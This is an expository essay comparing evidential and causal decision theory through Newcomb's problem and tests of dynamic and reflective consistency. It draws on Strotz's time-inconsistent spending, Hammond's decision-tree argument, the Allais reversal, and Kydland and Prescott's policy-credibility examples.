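# Dynamic and Reflective Consistency as Tests of Decision Theories

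## Decision theories, predictors and two kinds of consistency

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain of the consequences. A decision theory is a rule that selects an act based on what the agent believes and wants. Philosophers and economists have proposed several such rules. They give the same answer for most everyday choices but different answers, sometimes with large sums at stake, for choices that someone else has tried to predict.

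Much of the debate between supporters of rival decision theories relies on two tests. Dynamic consistency is whether an agent who follows a theory carries out the plans it would have chosen beforehand. Reflective consistency is whether the agent would be content to keep following the theory or would rather have a different one. Both tests require a few background concepts, most of which the rival camps share.

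### Acts, states and expected utility

A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Her options are *acts*, and the possibilities she is unsure about, here passing or failing, are *states* of the world. An act and a state together determine an *outcome*, such as passing without having had any fun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out Leonard Savage's formal theory, in which an act is a function from states to outcomes. The student's *credence* in a state is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. The *utility* of an outcome is a number for how much she values it, all things considered, including any concern she has for money, a friend's welfare or not lying.

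The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the student these utilities:

| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

She notices that she does better not to study if she is going to pass (5 against 1) and also if she is going to fail (−2 against −8). Not studying therefore *dominates* studying, meaning that it is better in every state, and she concludes that she shouldn't study. This is plainly bad reasoning, because studying raises her chance of passing. Suppose her credence that she will pass is 0.9 given that she studies and 0.2 given that she doesn't. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

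Nobody disputes the verdict. The dispute is over what "given that" means in it.

### The evidential and the causal formula

Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes the phrase to mean ordinary conditional probability. P(S | A), the probability of state S conditional on act A, is P(S & A) divided by P(A). The expected utility of an act is then

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A & Sᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the states. The weights on the states change with the act, and they change whenever the act is *evidence* about the state, whether or not it has any influence on it. In effect the agent asks how good it would be to learn that she was going to perform the act.

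Evidence and influence can come apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias: heads on the first toss is evidence that the second will land heads, but it does nothing to bring that about. Causal decision theorists think that a choice should go by influence alone. In David Lewis's version of causal decision theory (CDT), from 1981, the agent spreads her credence over *dependency hypotheses*, each of which is a full account of how the things she cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does now. Writing these as K₁, K₂ and so on, the expected utility of an act is

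EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × U(Kᵢ & A)

Here the weights do not vary with the act. This does not bring back the student's mistake, because the hypotheses now include the effect of studying. Suppose she gives credence 0.7 to "I would pass if I studied and fail if I didn't", 0.2 to "I would pass either way" and 0.1 to "I would fail either way". Studying has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1. Not studying has an expected value of 0.7 × (−2) + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6. These match her earlier numbers, as they should, since in this case the act is evidence about the exam only because it affects the exam.

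Readers who know some statistics may find the newer notation in Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) easier. In this notation, EDT maximises E(U | A = a) and CDT maximises E(U(a)). If the act is smoking, E(U | A = a) is the average utility of the people who in fact smoke, while E(U(a)) is the average utility there would be if an outside intervention made everybody smoke. An agent has only her own estimates of either to go on. Other versions of CDT, some of which use the probability of a conditional such as "if I were to do A, S would obtain", agree with Lewis's about the cases that matter here.

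### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which the two formulas give different results. Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. The case requires a *predictor*, an agent that forecasts another's choice better than chance and acts on the forecast.

A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (*one-boxing*) or take both (*two-boxing*). Earlier, a reliable predictor forecast what she would do. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, and left that box empty if it expected her to two-box. The predictor has since left. The agent knows all this and wants as much money as she can get.

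| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it pays $1,000 more in each column. Unlike the student, this agent cannot affect which column she is in. The causal formula also ranks two-boxing higher. Let q be her credence that the opaque box is full. The formula gives the first column weight q for either act, so one-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, which is greater whatever the value of q. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds an argument that Nozick had already noted. Imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice would be better for the agent. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is full or empty, so the agent already knows what a fully informed adviser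 would tell her.

By the evidential formula the answer flips. Let p be the predictor's accuracy, the same for both kinds of agent, and let utility be proportional to money. Conditional on one-boxing, the million is there with probability p. Conditional on two-boxing, it is there only if the predictor has slipped up, with probability 1 − p. So:

EU(one box) = 1,000,000p

EU(both boxes) = 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

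One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when the predictor's accuracy p is above 0.5005. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, the expected payoff is $950,000 for one-boxing and $51,000 for two-boxing. The threshold is so low because the sure $1,000 is tiny compared with the $1,000,000 prize. For a sure amount T and a prize M, the threshold is 1/2 + T/(2M), so raising the contents of the transparent box to $100,000 would raise the threshold to 0.55.

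Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without reaching a consensus. One-boxers argue that people who take only one box tend to end up richer. Two-boxers reply that the million was either in the box or not before anyone chose, so the choice can't affect whether it is there.

José Luis Bermúdez has challenged those who think the problem should change our view of EDT to describe in full one real decision in which an agent could rationally hold the probabilities the problem requires. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) analyses how a predictor could achieve significant accuracy and concludes that a person could plausibly face such a decision. The predictor need not be very accurate, since being right 51 times in 100 is enough on the evidential formula.

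The same structure can arise without a predictor. Two prisoners are held separately. If both confess, they serve five years each, and if both stay silent, they serve one year each. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. Confessing dominates. But suppose one prisoner is 80% confident that her partner, who thinks much as she does, will choose whatever she chooses. By the evidential formula, she expects to serve 4 years if she confesses and 2.4 if she stays silent. Because the two think alike, her choice is evidence about her partner's, just as it would be evidence about a predictor's forecast, although neither prisoner can influence the other.

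### Plans, decision points and precommitment

A table like the ones above has no room for time. When an agent has several choices to make in order, decision theorists draw a tree instead, with a *decision point* wherever the agent has to choose and a branch for each option. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* uses Ulysses, who must sail past an island of Sirens whose song makes sailors want to stay there for ever:

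```
[1] Before sailing
 |
 |-- has the crew tie him to the mast --> gets home, some humiliation
 |
 |-- sails unrestrained
      |
      [2] At the island
       |
       |-- stays with the Sirens -------> never gets home
       |
       |-- sails on --------------------> gets home, no humiliation
```

A *plan* (or *policy*) specifies what the agent does at every decision point it might reach. Ulysses can have himself tied up, sail free and stay, or sail free and carry on home. As he sets out, he prefers the last plan, but he knows he won't follow it, because at point 2 the song will have changed what he wants. So he has himself tied up. This is a *precommitment*, an earlier step that fixes what the agent will do later, whatever it then prefers. It gets him home, but with some humiliation that he would have avoided if he could have trusted himself to carry on home untied.

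### Two kinds of consistency

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if, when the time comes, it chooses the acts specified by the plan it would have chosen in advance. This condition has several exact versions, which give different verdicts when predictors are involved.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives an everyday example of dynamic inconsistency. A woman wants a decent retirement and always plans to save for it, but whenever a chance to save comes near, she prefers one more small indulgence first, and she may reach old age with very little. Rewards grow more attractive as they get closer, so a small reward close at hand can temporarily outweigh a bigger one far off. A workplace scheme that pays part of her salary directly into a pension fund, with a penalty for withdrawals, would hold her to her plan, as being tied to the mast held Ulysses to his.

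A decision procedure is *reflectively consistent* if an agent who uses it would not prefer to have a different one. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) describes an agent whose procedure fails this condition as looking at how she makes decisions and wishing she made them differently.

A baker decides each evening by asking what is best from that point on. At closing time any price is better than throwing the bread away, so he sells it for very little. His regular customers notice and start coming only at closing time. He would earn more if he were the sort of baker who never cuts his prices, and he would rather be that baker, but each evening the discount still seems sensible to him.

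The baker's values, unlike the saver's, don't change. He wants money all day, and his trouble comes from other people's expectations of him. Yudkowsky holds that every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, since it wishes that its later self would decide differently, but that an agent can be reflectively inconsistent without being dynamically inconsistent. How far this is right depends on how dynamic consistency is defined.

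### What a predictor changes

Ulysses needs ropes and the saver needs penalties only because they can't trust themselves. When a predictor is involved, even an agent whose preferences never change may want to restrict its later choices, because what it would do later affects what it is offered.

A predictor must base its forecast on something that exists at the time, such as a scan of the agent's brain or her record in similar cases. Whatever it uses helps to cause the forecast, and that same thing, or something closely tied to it, also helps to cause the agent's later choice. An agent who changes her dispositions before the forecast therefore affects what the predictor offers her, whereas a choice made after the forecast has no such effect and is only evidence about what the predictor has already done.

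Derek Parfit's example, which draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, shows the first half of this in an ordinary robbery. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a quarter of an hour, and he begins to rave. The robber can see that threats will no longer get the safe open, so he has no reason to carry them out, and his best course is to leave before the police come. The man benefited from reasoning badly because the robber could see how he was reasoning.

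Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem can bind herself to take only one box before the predictor makes its forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set the predictor's accuracy at 99% and observe that a follower of CDT would readily accept this offer. Binding herself would probably *cause* the predictor to expect one-boxing, so it is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she stays free, she will two-box, the predictor will probably foresee this, and her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 to bind herself. If she receives the same offer once the boxes are in place, the same formula values it at minus $1,000. A follower of EDT would not need to bind herself in this problem, since she would take one box anyway.

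A strong correlation between an act and a bad outcome is not enough to make a follower of CDT want to bind herself in advance. Suppose that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, nearly always, a fatal cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence of cancer, much as two-boxing is evidence of an empty box. But a follower of CDT would turn down a device that bound her not to smoke, because she would lose the pleasure and run the same risk of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that predictors and lesions differ in a way that matters for choice. Causal decision theorists usually reply that there is no such difference at the moment of choice, because in both cases something the agent can no longer affect has settled whether she gets the large prize, and she controls only the small one.

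Causal decision theorists can accept that the restraint is worth buying. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can say that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction is made, but still irrational to one-box once the boxes are on the table. Yudkowsky thinks this concedes too much. He counts an agent's wish for a different decision procedure against CDT, provided the problem is fair, meaning that payoffs depend only on what agents decide and not on how they decide it.

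## Keeping to a plan: the economics of choice over time

Economists were studying agents who abandon their own plans more than a decade before Nozick published Newcomb's problem. In their cases, which involve no predictor, an agent makes a plan and later departs from it even though nothing unexpected has happened. The reasons for her departure point to the assumptions needed for an agent to keep to a plan, and a predictor removes one of them.

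### A spending plan that does not last

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined a person who has a fixed stock of money to spend over some period and knows exactly what she will want and what she will be able to buy. She picks the plan that looks best today, and Strotz asked whether she would follow it if she could reconsider later. In his model, the value she places today (date τ) on spending at a later date t is the utility of that spending multiplied by a weight, λ(t − τ). The weight depends on how far off the date is, so it changes as the date gets closer.

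Suppose a woman inherits $33,000, which earns no interest, to spend over three years. She gives the current year a weight of 1, the next year 1/2 and the year after that 1/3. Her utility is logarithmic, so the value of an extra dollar in any year is inversely proportional to what she spends that year. Under her best plan, an extra dollar has the same weighted value in every year, since otherwise she could gain by moving money from one year to another. She therefore plans to spend in proportion to the weights, in the ratio 6:3:2.

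| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan as seen in year 1 | $18,000 | $9,000 | $6,000 |
| Best plan as seen in year 2 | already spent | $10,000 | $5,000 |

When year 2 arrives, she has $15,000 left, as she intended. But year 2 now has a weight of 1 and year 3 a weight of 1/2, so she wants to divide the money 2:1 instead of 3:2. She drops the plan although she has learned nothing new.

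For the woman to keep to her plan, the relative weight of any two dates must stay the same whenever she looks at them. Seen from year 1, the weight of year 3 relative to year 2 is λ(2)/λ(1). Seen from year 2, it is λ(1)/λ(0). If all such ratios are equal, each extra year of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor k, and with λ(0) = 1 this gives λ(d) = kᵈ for a delay of d years. Economists call this exponential discounting. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, for example, she would want in year 1 to divide the last two years' money 2 : 1, and would still want that division in year 2. Strotz proved for continuous time that people in his model confirm their earlier plans if and only if they discount at a constant rate.

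She can favour particular dates and still meet the condition. Strotz's example is valuing champagne more on one's birthday than on other days. This preference doesn't disrupt her plans as long as the extra value depends on the calendar date and not on how far away it is.

According to Strotz, people who foresee the problem can respond in two ways. The first is precommitment. From her standpoint in year 1, the heiress should be willing to give up about $145 of the $15,000 to lock in the original division. Strotz thought people joined Christmas savings clubs with poor returns for the same reason, and he took his own salary in twelve instalments even though nine would have earned him interest. He thought precommitment was not more common because people are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and so will also pay to keep their options open. The second response, which he called consistent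 planning, is to choose the best plan among those one will actually carry out.

Strotz did not think that dropping the plan was irrational in itself. He compared a person over time to a series of individuals, each with her own view of how to divide the money. The heiress's first plan is better than her second by her standards in year 1 but worse by her standards in year 2. Her inconsistency alone doesn't settle which standards she ought to follow.

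### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

In 1976, the economist Peter Hammond moved the problem from consumption to decision trees. In his example, a person is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. Lotito also works through this example in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*.

```
[1] Before starting
 |
 |-- abstains ----------> no pleasure, no harm
 |
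 |-- takes the drug
      |
      [2] After starting
       |
       |-- stops -------> pleasure, no harm
       |
       |-- carries on --> addiction
```

At point 1 she would most like to take the drug and then stop, and would least like to become an addict. But at point 2 she will prefer to carry on. To compare the ways she might handle this, suppose that at point 1 she values stopping in time at 10, abstaining at 6 and addiction at 0, and that at point 2 she values carrying on at 8 and stopping at 3.

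| Chooser | What she does | Value at point 1 | Value at point 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Starts, then carries on | 0 | 8 |
| Sophisticated | Abstains | 6 | never gets there |
| Resolute | Starts, then stops | 10 | 3 |

A *naive* chooser ignores the coming change. She picks whatever plan looks best at each point, so she starts the drug meaning to stop and becomes an addict. A *sophisticated* chooser does what Strotz called consistent planning. She predicts that she would carry on, so she rules out "take it and stop" and abstains, because she prefers that to addiction. If a clinic could force her to stop at a cost of 1, she would do better to start the drug and pay for the clinic, leaving her with 9.

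The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third approach in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A *resolute* chooser also foresees that she will want to carry on, but she adopts the plan that is best at the start and keeps to it, even when it requires the option she then likes less. She gets 10 and doesn't pay for a clinic.

An obvious objection to resolute choice is that addiction may leave the agent unable to keep to her plan. A deeper objection is that, even if she has the willpower, she prefers to carry on at point 2, and it is hard to see why an earlier decision, made with different preferences, should count against that. McClennen replies on pragmatic grounds that an agent who can treat her plan as settling the matter does better overall than one who has to plan around her own later choices. Yudkowsky thinks it would be better still to use a procedure that gives the same answer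 at every time, so that the agent needs no resolve.

Sophisticated choice has a drawback besides the lost pleasure. The sophisticated chooser would take the drug if it were not addictive, because carrying on would not be an option. Adding that option makes her abstain, even though she ranks it last and never picks it. Hammond generalises the point in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, where he summarises his 1976 paper. Under certain assumptions, naive and sophisticated choices correspond to a single preference relation only when both choosers behave alike.

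### The Allais reversal and the two-cent loss

The heiress and the drug user value things differently as time passes. Plans can also fail for someone whose attitudes to money and risk stay the same throughout. The standard example comes from a pattern of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Yudkowsky's version has four gambles:

- **A:** a 33/34 chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing.
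- **B:** $2,400 for certain.
- **C:** a 33/100 chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing.
- **D:** a 34/100 chance of $2,400, otherwise nothing.

Many people prefer B to A but C to D. Yet C is just a 34/100 chance of playing A, and D is a 34/100 chance of getting B. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. Set the utility of nothing at 0. Preferring B to A then means that

u($2,400) > (33/34) × u($2,500)

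and multiplying both sides by 34/100 gives

(34/100) × u($2,400) > (33/100) × u($2,500)

which ranks D above C.

Suppose someone with these preferences would pay a penny to act on either of them. At noon a bookmaker will roll a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and she gets nothing. Otherwise, her prize depends on how a switch is set at 12:05. If it is set to Y, she gets $2,400. If it is set to X, the bookmaker rolls a 34-sided die and pays her $2,500 unless it shows 34. The switch starts at Y.

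Before noon, X amounts to gamble C and Y to gamble D, so she pays a penny to move the switch to X. If the game continues after the first die roll, X now amounts to gamble A and Y to gamble B, so she pays another penny to move the switch back to Y. She has then spent two cents, and the switch is where it started. If the first roll ends the game at noon, she has spent one cent and gained nothing. In either case, she would have done better by leaving the switch alone.

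This is how a naive chooser plays. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she would switch back, so she keeps her penny and leaves the switch at Y, which gives her gamble D although she prefers C. A resolute chooser pays a penny for X and doesn't touch the switch again, so she gets C for one cent. The two-cent loss therefore requires a lack of foresight as well as the Allais preferences, and a defender of those preferences can blame the lack of foresight. Lotito credits Howard Raiffa with first using a two-stage version of the Allais problem, in 1968, to argue that the preferences themselves were at fault. Hammond later made a much more general argument for that conclusion.

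### Hammond's argument from trees to expected utility

Axioms for expected utility usually include the existence of a preference ordering. Hammond wanted to derive the ordering from how a reasonable agent behaves in decision trees. He published the argument in 1988 and restated it in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1991). It starts from a rule that picks out the acceptable choices at every decision point, and it places three conditions on the rule:

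1. The rule covers every logically possible finite tree.
2. At any decision point, the rule permits the same choices whether the tree began there or earlier. Hammond calls this consistency in subtrees.
3. If two trees make the same probability distributions over consequences available, the rule leads to the same distributions in both. Hammond calls this consequentialism, and it makes the shape of the tree irrelevant.

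Together these imply that the agent's choices reveal a complete and transitive preference ordering that satisfies the *independence axiom*. Under this axiom, an agent prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when she prefers "p with probability α, otherwise r" to "q with probability α, otherwise r", for any third lottery r and any α above zero.

Two small decision trees show where independence comes from. In the first, the agent chooses between the two mixtures at the outset. In the second, a chance event comes first. With probability 1 − α she gets r and has nothing to decide, and with probability α she gets to choose between p and q. Both trees offer the same two overall distributions, so by the third condition she must end up with the same one in each. By the second condition, she must choose between p and q in the second tree as she would if that were the whole problem. So she picks the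 mixture containing p in the first tree if and only if she would pick p over q on their own. The noon game has this form, with α = 34/100 and r paying nothing. Someone with Allais preferences picks C when she chooses at the outset, but after the die she picks B, which amounts to choosing D.

A decision tree without chance shows how the ordering arises. Suppose the agent would pick a from a, b and c. Now let her first choose whether to take b or move on to a choice between a and c. She must still end up with a, so she must move on and then pick a over c. By the second condition, she must also pick a when only a and c are on offer. So removing an option she didn't want can't change her choice, a requirement that the sophisticated drug user violates.

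Expected utility also requires the assumption that acceptable choices do not change abruptly when probabilities change slightly. Hammond points out that without it, an agent could always maximise the chance of the best prize and consider the chance of the second-best only to break ties. She would meet all three conditions, but no utility function would represent her preferences.

Hammond describes his second condition as almost a tautology, because an agent who has reached a decision point faces only the rest of the tree. The condition is also weaker than what Strotz wanted. Lotito notes that even naive choices count as consistent on Hammond's definition, since each step belongs to some plan. The naive drug user satisfies the condition, because she would keep taking the drug at point 2 whether or not she had planned to stop. She fails the third condition, because she would take the drug and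 then stop if she could make one irrevocable choice at the start, but in the tree she ends up addicted.

McClennen thought Hammond's argument involved more than an appeal to consequences. In *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), a chapter of his book, he argues that Hammond's framework is closely related to his own, which has four separate conditions. One concerns choices that an agent makes entirely at the outset. The other three require her to do what she planned, to choose the same way in a decision tree as in an equivalent one-off choice, and to base her choice at each point only on what can still happen. An agent with Allais preferences has to give up at least one of these last three, and which one depends on how she handles her plans.

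| Chooser in the noon game | What she faces | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | D, and a loss of one or two cents | Doing what she planned |
| Sophisticated | D | Choosing alike in a tree and in a one-off choice |
| Resolute | C, less one cent | Choosing only by what can still happen |

### Separability and the risks that came to nothing

The resolute chooser gives up *separability*, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, not on past or unrealised branches. Allais's original gambles show why someone might reject it. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

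In an 11% branch, both pairs offer the same choice between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. They differ only in the other 89%, where the agent gets $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second, whatever she chooses. People who choose in the usual way let the 89% branch affect what they want in the 11% branch. Perhaps ending up with nothing feels worse to them when they could have been sure of a million.

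Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that such people need not break their plans. On his view, a risk that an agent has run and survived can still matter to her. At 12:05 in the noon game, she should still compare C with D, which include the 66/100 chance of nothing she has already borne, rather than compare gambles A and B as if the game had just begun. She preferred C before noon and still does, so she leaves the switch at X and keeps her second penny.

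More exactly, let V be her ranking of whole lotteries, and suppose she reaches a point with probability α and would otherwise have received r. At that point she prefers p to q if and only if V ranks "p with probability α, otherwise r" above "q with probability α, otherwise r". Her later preferences then agree with her earlier ones by construction, whether or not V obeys the independence axiom. Lotito regards this as similar in effect to McClennen's solution, though formally different. McClennen's agent sticks to her plan even when she would otherwise prefer to depart from it, whereas Machina's agent prefers, all things considered, to carry on as planned.

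Machina gives the example of a mother who has one treat to give to her son or her daughter. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. This preference violates expected utility theory if the only outcomes are who gets the treat, since a mixture of two equally good outcomes can't be better than both. She tosses the coin and the daughter wins. The son then reminds her that she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, and asks for another toss. She tells him that he has had his chance. If she looked only at what could still happen, she would have to toss again after every toss.

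Hammond can answer that the outcomes are described in too little detail. Getting a treat through a fair toss and getting it as a favour are different consequences, and once the description includes that difference, the mother satisfies his conditions. He treats resolutions the same way. If keeping one's word to oneself matters, then whether one kept it is part of the consequences. But he admits that if we may always add whatever seems relevant to the description, consequentialism becomes a tautology. It rules something out only once we agree which features of an outcome may count, and he would rather debate that directly.

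Without separability, two people with the same beliefs, tastes and options may have to choose differently because they ran different risks in the past. Someone who has forgotten which risks she ran may not know what she prefers. Machina also has to say how far back to look, since everyone has run a vast number of risks that came to nothing. Defenders of separability avoid these problems, but they must either call the Allais preferences irrational or redescribe the prizes.

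### When the best plan stays best

Under certain assumptions, an agent who maximises expected utility never has to choose between keeping to her plan and looking only ahead. Suppose that one of finitely many states s is true, and that P(s) is the agent's credence in each before she learns anything. She will then receive some evidence. The evidence divides the states into *cells*, where each cell E contains the states in which she would see the same thing. A plan f assigns an act f(E) to each cell, and U(a, s) is the utility of doing act a in state s. The classical result requires three assumptions:

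1. The probabilities of the states, and the evidence she gets in each, do not depend on her plan or her acts.
2. Her utilities stay fixed, and her payoff in a state depends only on that state and on what she actually does in it.
3. She updates by conditioning, so that after seeing E her credence in s is P(s | E).

The value of a plan in advance is the sum over all states of P(s) × U(f(E), s), where E is the cell that contains s. Grouping the states by cell turns this into

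V(f) = Σ_E P(E) × W(f(E), E)

where W(a, E) is the sum, over the states s in E, of P(s | E) × U(a, s). Cells with zero probability contribute nothing. W(a, E) is also exactly the expected utility that the agent assigns to act a once she has seen E.

Each term in the sum depends on the plan only through the act it assigns to that cell. Suppose the best plan assigned to some cell E, with P(E) > 0, an act that the agent would not consider best on seeing E. Replacing it with a better act b would raise the plan's value by P(E) × [W(b, E) − W(f(E), E)], which is positive, and leave every other term unchanged, so the original plan would not have been the best. The best plan therefore contains a best act for every cell that she might reach with positive probability, and when she gets there she has no reason to depart from it. Conversely, choosing the best act in each cell produces the best plan.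 If she has further decisions to make after seeing E, the same proof works with f(E) standing for her whole remaining plan.

A medical decision illustrates the sum. A patient has a 20% chance of having an infection. A test comes back positive for 90% of people who have the infection and 10% of people who don't, so a positive result has a probability of 0.26 and a negative one 0.74. Treatment lowers her utility by 3 units and cures the infection if there is one, while an untreated infection lowers it by 10. Each entry below shows how much that cell contributes to the value of a plan.

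| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | −0.78 | −2.22 |
| Don't treat | −1.80 | −0.20 |

She has four plans, and the value of each is the sum of one entry from each column. The best plan, treating only after a positive result, is worth −0.98. Never treating is worth −2, always treating −3, and treating only after a negative result −4.02. She can find the best plan by comparing the entries within each column separately, which is the same comparison she will make when the result arrives.

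In each of the earlier failures, at least one of the proof's assumptions doesn't hold. The heiress and the drug user don't have fixed utilities. Someone with Allais preferences doesn't value a plan as a probability-weighted sum, so her valuation doesn't split into a separate part for each cell.

A predictor breaks the first assumption. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, let the two states be a full opaque box and an empty one. Before the forecast, a follower of CDT gives the full box a probability of 0.99 if she binds herself to one-box and 0.01 if she stays free. Once the boxes are in place, she gives it the same probability for either act. She therefore ranks the plans and the acts using different probabilities, and the proof no longer applies, even though her utilities are unchanged and she has updated on her evidence.

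Redefining the states does not restore the result. If a state describes only how the predictor responds to different kinds of agent, its probability may be independent of her plan, but her payoff in that state depends on what the predictor foresaw as well as on what she does, which violates the second assumption.

Yudkowsky describes how a causal decision theorist can defend herself with this difference. Unlike Ulysses, she has not reversed any preference, since she prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 both before and after the forecast. She binds herself only to influence the predictor, much as a player in one of McClennen's two-player games commits herself to change her opponent's move.

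A predictor can also link cells. If what it gives the agent after one piece of evidence depends on what it expects her to do after another, then changing f(E) also changes terms in the sum that belong to other cells. She can no longer maximise each term separately, and the best overall policy may require an act that looks like a loss in the cell where she performs it.

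## Commitments that other agents can foresee

Strotz's heiress drops her plan because her preferences shift. In the 1970s, economists showed that a planner with fixed preferences can also drop a plan when other people base their decisions on what they expect the planner to do. Philosophers then found similar cases involving games, promises and threats. They disagreed about whether an agent who benefits from being disposed to do something thereby has a reason to do it.

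### A policy that nobody believes

Suppose a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, but would pay for dams and levees if houses were already there. It announces that it will never pay for flood defences. People expect it to change its mind once enough of them live there, so they build houses, and the government builds the levees. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give this example and a similar one about patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that policy would have had little reason to invent anything.

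Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its usual rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. For example, let x be the inflation rate and z the rate people expected, both in per cent, and let unemployment be 5 + z − x. The government wants to minimize its loss, which is x² plus four times the unemployment rate.

| | People expect 0% | People expect 2% |
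|---|---|---|
| Government delivers 0% | Unemployment 5%, loss 20 | Unemployment 7%, loss 28 |
| Government delivers 2% | Unemployment 3%, loss 16 | Unemployment 5%, loss 24 |

If people will foresee whatever the government does, its best plan is 0% inflation, with a loss of 20. It announces this plan. But if people believed the announcement, the government could reduce its loss to 16 by delivering 2%. People know this, so they expect 2%. The government then does best to deliver 2%, because delivering 0% would push unemployment up to 7%. The country ends up with 2% inflation and no less unemployment than under the announced plan.

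As in Newcomb's problem, one row is better in both columns, and the column depends on what someone else expected. On the day, the government treats z as fixed. Its loss then changes with inflation at the rate 2x − 4, so the loss is lowest at x = 2, whatever people expected. When the government chooses a policy that people will foresee, z moves with x and unemployment stays at 5%. The loss then changes at the rate 2x and is lowest at x = 0. Kydland and Prescott prove more generally that, with two periods, the later policy that looks best when the time comes is also best overall only if it doesn't affect people's earlier decisions, or if changes in those decisions don't affect the government's objective.

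Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is best at each date, given what has already happened and given that the government will choose later policies in the same way. This is Strotz's consistent planning applied to a government. By this definition, the 2% policy is consistent and the better 0% policy is inconsistent, which is why their paper's subtitle is "The Inconsistency of Optimal Plans".

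The government in this story need not be short-sighted or selfish. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem can arise even when all households are identical and the government wants only what is best for them. She adds that the households' interests are symmetric but not shared. In her model, each household wants a good markup on what it sells and low prices from everyone else, so they would all gain if they could all be fooled into asking for less.

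One remedy is a rule that the government cannot change later, and another is reputation. Suppose the game repeats every year, and people expect 0% as long as the government has always delivered it, but 2% forever after a lapse. A lapse reduces the government's loss by 4 once and increases it by 4 in every later year. If the government gives each year's loss a fraction β of the weight of the previous year's, a lapse reduces its total loss only if 4 is greater than 4β/(1 − β), that is, if β is below 1/2.

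Reputation works less well when people cannot see what the government did. Stokey compares a central bank that sets the growth of the money supply with one that pegs the exchange rate. People can see the exchange rate directly, but they can only infer money growth from inflation, which also varies by chance, so they will sometimes punish a bank that kept its word on money growth. A bank may do better with the peg even if it gives the bank looser control over inflation.

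### A player who would pay for a commitment

Two agents who meet only once cannot rely on reputation. McClennen described such a case in 1985, and Yudkowsky discusses it. Row first chooses between No-D and D, and Column then chooses between No-U and U. Each cell lists Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

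Column gets 1 more by playing U, whatever Row has done. Row foresees this and plays D, which gives her 2 instead of 1. They both end up with 2, although another outcome would have given Row 4 and Column 3.

In the prisoner's dilemma both players have a dominant option, but here only Column does. If Row expected No-U, she would choose No-D of her own accord, because it would give her 4 instead of 3. McClennen therefore traces the problem to Column's own disposition to maximise.

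If Column could visibly bind himself to play No-U, he would get 3 instead of 2, so he should be willing to give up anything up to 1 to do it. In McClennen's example, using the device might reduce his payoff by 0.2, to 2.8. Column wants the device because of its effect on Row. He doesn't expect to change his mind, since he prefers 4 to 3 both before and after Row moves.

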